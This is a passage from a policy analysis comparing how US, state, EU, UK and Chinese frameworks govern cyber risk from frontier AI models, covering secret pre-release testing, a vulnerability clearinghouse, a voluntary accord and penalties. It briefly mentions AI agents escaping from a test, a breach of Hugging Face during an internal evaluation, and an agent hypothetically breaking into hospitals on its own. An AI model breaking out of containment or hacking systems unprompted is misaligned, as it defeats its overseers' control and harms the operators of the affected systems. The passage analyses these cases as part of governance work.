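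The 30-day review comes before the trusted partners get the model, so it may delay defenders' access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, calls the change a "game changer" because companies can fit a shorter review into their other preparations without delaying a release. If he is wrong and the review adds a full month, defenders lose 14% to 25% of the four to seven months by which AISI estimated that closed models lead open-weight ones. A 90-day delay would have taken up 43% to 75% of that lead.

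A month is plenty of time to run existing tests but not enough to build new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved the Zero Energy range in about 15 hours, but AISI needed five months to build it. The American agencies would therefore need harder tests ready before the models arrive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part or the agencies defined covered models too narrowly. It warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it must set up.

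Some of the measures that followed the order are binding, though not on AI developers. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* identifies the clearest enforceable measure as a 10 June directive that requires civilian federal agencies to stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores when deciding which flaws to address first. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. American computer crime law mostly covers intentional acts, so it applies much more clearly to the hospital gang than to a company whose agents escape from a test.

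### A framework that the public can't read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. According to Fortune (2026), the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The order makes the benchmarks and the threshold secret but has no provision for keeping the framework itself secret. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

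Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from unnamed people who attended briefings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access, and logs who uses it. Officials asked for models as close as possible to the version the public would get.

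That last request makes sense for testing the product, including its safeguards. It is less helpful for learning what the model could do without safeguards, or for protecting the developer's own systems during training. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. A developer can't recall published weights, so a review before release matters most for open models. The order refers to "AI models" and doesn't exclude open ones. Many open models are still behind the frontier and many come from China, so the government may have thought it would gain little by including them. But if an American company published the weights of the model in the example, the framework as described would not cover it.

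Secrecy about the benchmarks is easier to justify than secrecy about the trusted partners. Developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, and attackers learn nothing from it. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are already saturated, as happened to Cybench. Secrecy about the partners doesn't make the tests any better. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them, so a hospital group that wants early access can't know what it would have to show.

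CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system, despite what the order says, and asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so at least one foreign body still had access that the public lacks.

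Whether the framework can fairly be called "licensing" depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part. In June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing power, the government used export controls against Anthropic's two best models. The disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order and doesn't change export law. The government's action gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, even though the framework itself includes no power to punish them for staying out.

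### Gold Eagle and the backlog of flaws

The order's clearinghouse deals with the kind of backlog that limited Project Glasswing. It must stop different organisations from scanning for the same flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. A senior official promised that a team of government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" the flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

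Gold Eagle cannot compel anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination effort and reports that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect its data. The lack of detail on data protection is a serious omission, because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

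By August the programme had working software. It receives reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes those that qualify to the case system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already used for coordinated disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the agency sees it as a supplement to companies' own work. Checking for duplicates is useful because many of Anthropic's reports repeated its own earlier findings.

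However, it doesn't produce patches. For the volunteer in the earlier example, who had 30 reports and could fix two flaws a month, removing 12 duplicates and false alarms would cut the wait for the last fix from 15 months to nine, which is still much longer than the usual 90 days. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first.

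### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber risks, and makes sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that those controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

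The clause on unintended hacking is unusual because it covers accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, while most documents in this field deal with what users do. But the document contains no capability threshold and doesn't say what an auditor should do about a bad result. The companies also hire their own auditors.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed in early December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the June order towards self-policing. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report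 on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American laws on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

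The law requires the company to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but does not set a cyber threshold. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same figures.

The definition also covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If the hospital gang used a model to write ransomware and then ran the attack itself, the harm would probably fall outside the definition, however many operations the hospitals cancelled. An agent that broke into the hospitals by itself would meet the autonomy requirement, but one regional outage might not reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law, like the company thresholds that require full autonomy,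 therefore fits the Hugging Face incident better than it fits most of the attackers Anthropic has caught, although that incident caused far too little damage to qualify.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable in court. A developer that promised to halt development at a certain threshold and then carried on could face a penalty. This risk gives careful companies some reason to promise less. A company can still change a promise if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

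New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but sets a much shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents. Repeat violations carry fines of up to $3 million. Illinois has a bill, SB 315. OpenAI says the California, New York and Illinois measures share common requirements, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes them as moving the country towards a common baseline. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company would find one set of rules easier to follow than three.

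### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and it requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act another way. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt such a model from these duties. If the developer in the example offers its open model in Europe, it has duties there that the American framework doesn't impose.

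Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code must examine. The Code describes it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. This includes lowering barriers for attackers and increasing the impact of attacks, so it covers helping novices gain new skills as well as helping experts work faster.

For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on capability, and explains how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

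The company still chooses its own tiers, so the difficulties with words such as "significant" and "hardened" remain. But it must defend them to the EU's AI Office, whereas the Seoul commitments left companies largely to judge themselves. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for an evaluator but can't find one.

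Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's $1 million fine would be about 0.005% of a similar company's turnover, so it would matter mainly because of the publicity.

### Guidance and testing without penalties

NIST, the American standards institute, published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It advises developers to write down who might misuse a model and how, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, protect it from theft, and release it only when the risk is under control. An appendix applies this advice to cyber misuse. The advice is sound and close to the ordinary risk management cycle, but following it is voluntary.

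No British law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. AISI tests models when companies agree, and it can't block a release. Its influence comes from what it finds and publishes, such as the Zero Energy results. The NCSC's guidance is mainly for organisations that defend networks or run agents. British computer crime law would apply to the hospital gang once it attacked a British hospital.

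In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025, with cyber offence among its risks. They analyse each risk by where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes it possible. If a model crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. In the laboratory's first tests, every model was below the yellow line for cyber offence, but those models are now more than a year old. The framework is voluntary, but the laboratory is state-backed, so Chinese regulators may give its views some weight.

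| | US order and framework | EU Code | California | NIST draft | UK testing | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Not public | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without human oversight | Developer writes it | Simulated attacks on networks | Setting, source of threat and capability |
| Threshold | Classified | Developer's risk tiers | Developer's own | Developer's own | None | Yellow and red lines |
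| Testing | Classified, if developer agrees | Required | Developer describes its own | Recommended | By AISI, if developer agrees | By developer |
| Defensive benefit | A goal, with no test | Not in the acceptance criteria | Developer may count it | Left to developer | Not a release test | Not part of the lines |
| Access | Trusted partners, chosen with officials | Vetted or staged access is an option | No rule | Limits suggested | Developer decides | Restricted above yellow line |
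| Safeguards | Secure storage and logs during review | Required until risk is acceptable | Developer must follow its own | Recommended | Tested, not required | Stronger above yellow line |
| Outside review | Government, up to 30 days | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes any it uses | Recommended | AISI | Recommended |
| Penalty for developer | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None | None |

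The frameworks differ most in how they treat defensive benefit, and the American order is the most favourable to it. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Biometric Update notes that the order leaves open whether such organisations have the staff to run these tools safely. The order also doesn't weigh the benefit to these organisations against the risk of misuse, because it gives the government no power to refuse a release.

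The European criteria work more like the ceiling discussed earlier. A model that saved hospitals ten times what it cost them would still have to meet the risk tiers. Benefit can't excuse an unacceptable risk, but it can still shape how a company releases a model. For example, the developer can give the model only to vetted defenders, which lowers the risk and keeps much of the benefit. California leaves the matter to each company, so a company could write a net-benefit rule into its framework and obey the law by following it.

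### Grades for company frameworks

California and the EU both base their rules on documents that companies write, so the quality of those documents now matters legally as well as ethically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks had no numerical risk tolerance and no capability threshold at which the company would stop development.

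People from SaferAI assigned the scores using criteria that resemble SaferAI's own framework, so a company with a different but reasonable approach might score badly. The scores are also based on what a company wrote, so OpenAI's pause of some training in August 2026 is better evidence about its behaviour than a percentage score from 2025.

The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is broader. Outside experts give companies letter grades for their conduct as well as their written policies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the winter 2025 edition, a C+. Neither assessment grades cyber separately, so a company could have improved its handling of cyber risk substantially without much effect on its result.

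Coggins and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any particular mitigation. How strongly the text binds the company matters more now that California can enforce it, because a court can do little with a sentence that only "encourages" something. OpenAI has since conceded part of this point in its policy papers, writing in a call for federal legislation that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

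### OpenAI's proposals for federal law

OpenAI set out its plan in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on 3 June, the day after the executive order. It wants Congress to turn the common parts of the state laws into a national framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The plan would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal body for frontier safety and prepare the rest of government for the harm AI might do.

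OpenAI later called for legislation that would set mandatory rules based on capability, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. None of these measures determines when defensive benefit justifies a cyber risk, so Congress could require all of them and still leave that decision to the company.

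The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's blueprint didn't admit the full scope of the problem but exceeded expectations, and stressed that much would depend on the details. Another commentator quoted there highlighted its proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, which goes well beyond the voluntary June framework.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would cost them little, while a smaller company would need a new department to comply. It also says OpenAI is selective about state laws. The company has warned states against "mission creep" and was silent about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions.

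Congress could address the objection about small companies by copying California's revenue threshold. Existing good practice is also worth writing into law, because companies have dropped promises before when competition made them inconvenient. But if the largest companies already meet every requirement, the law would do little to reduce the risk from their current models, which are the ones that can take over a hardened network.

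A federal law could do less if cyber capability spreads as OpenAI expects. In its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued that this capability would not stay with a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and open models improve. Congress can require tests of a model built in California, but it has much less hold over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. Once a gang that targets hospitals has downloaded those weights, no rule about release affects what the gang does with them.
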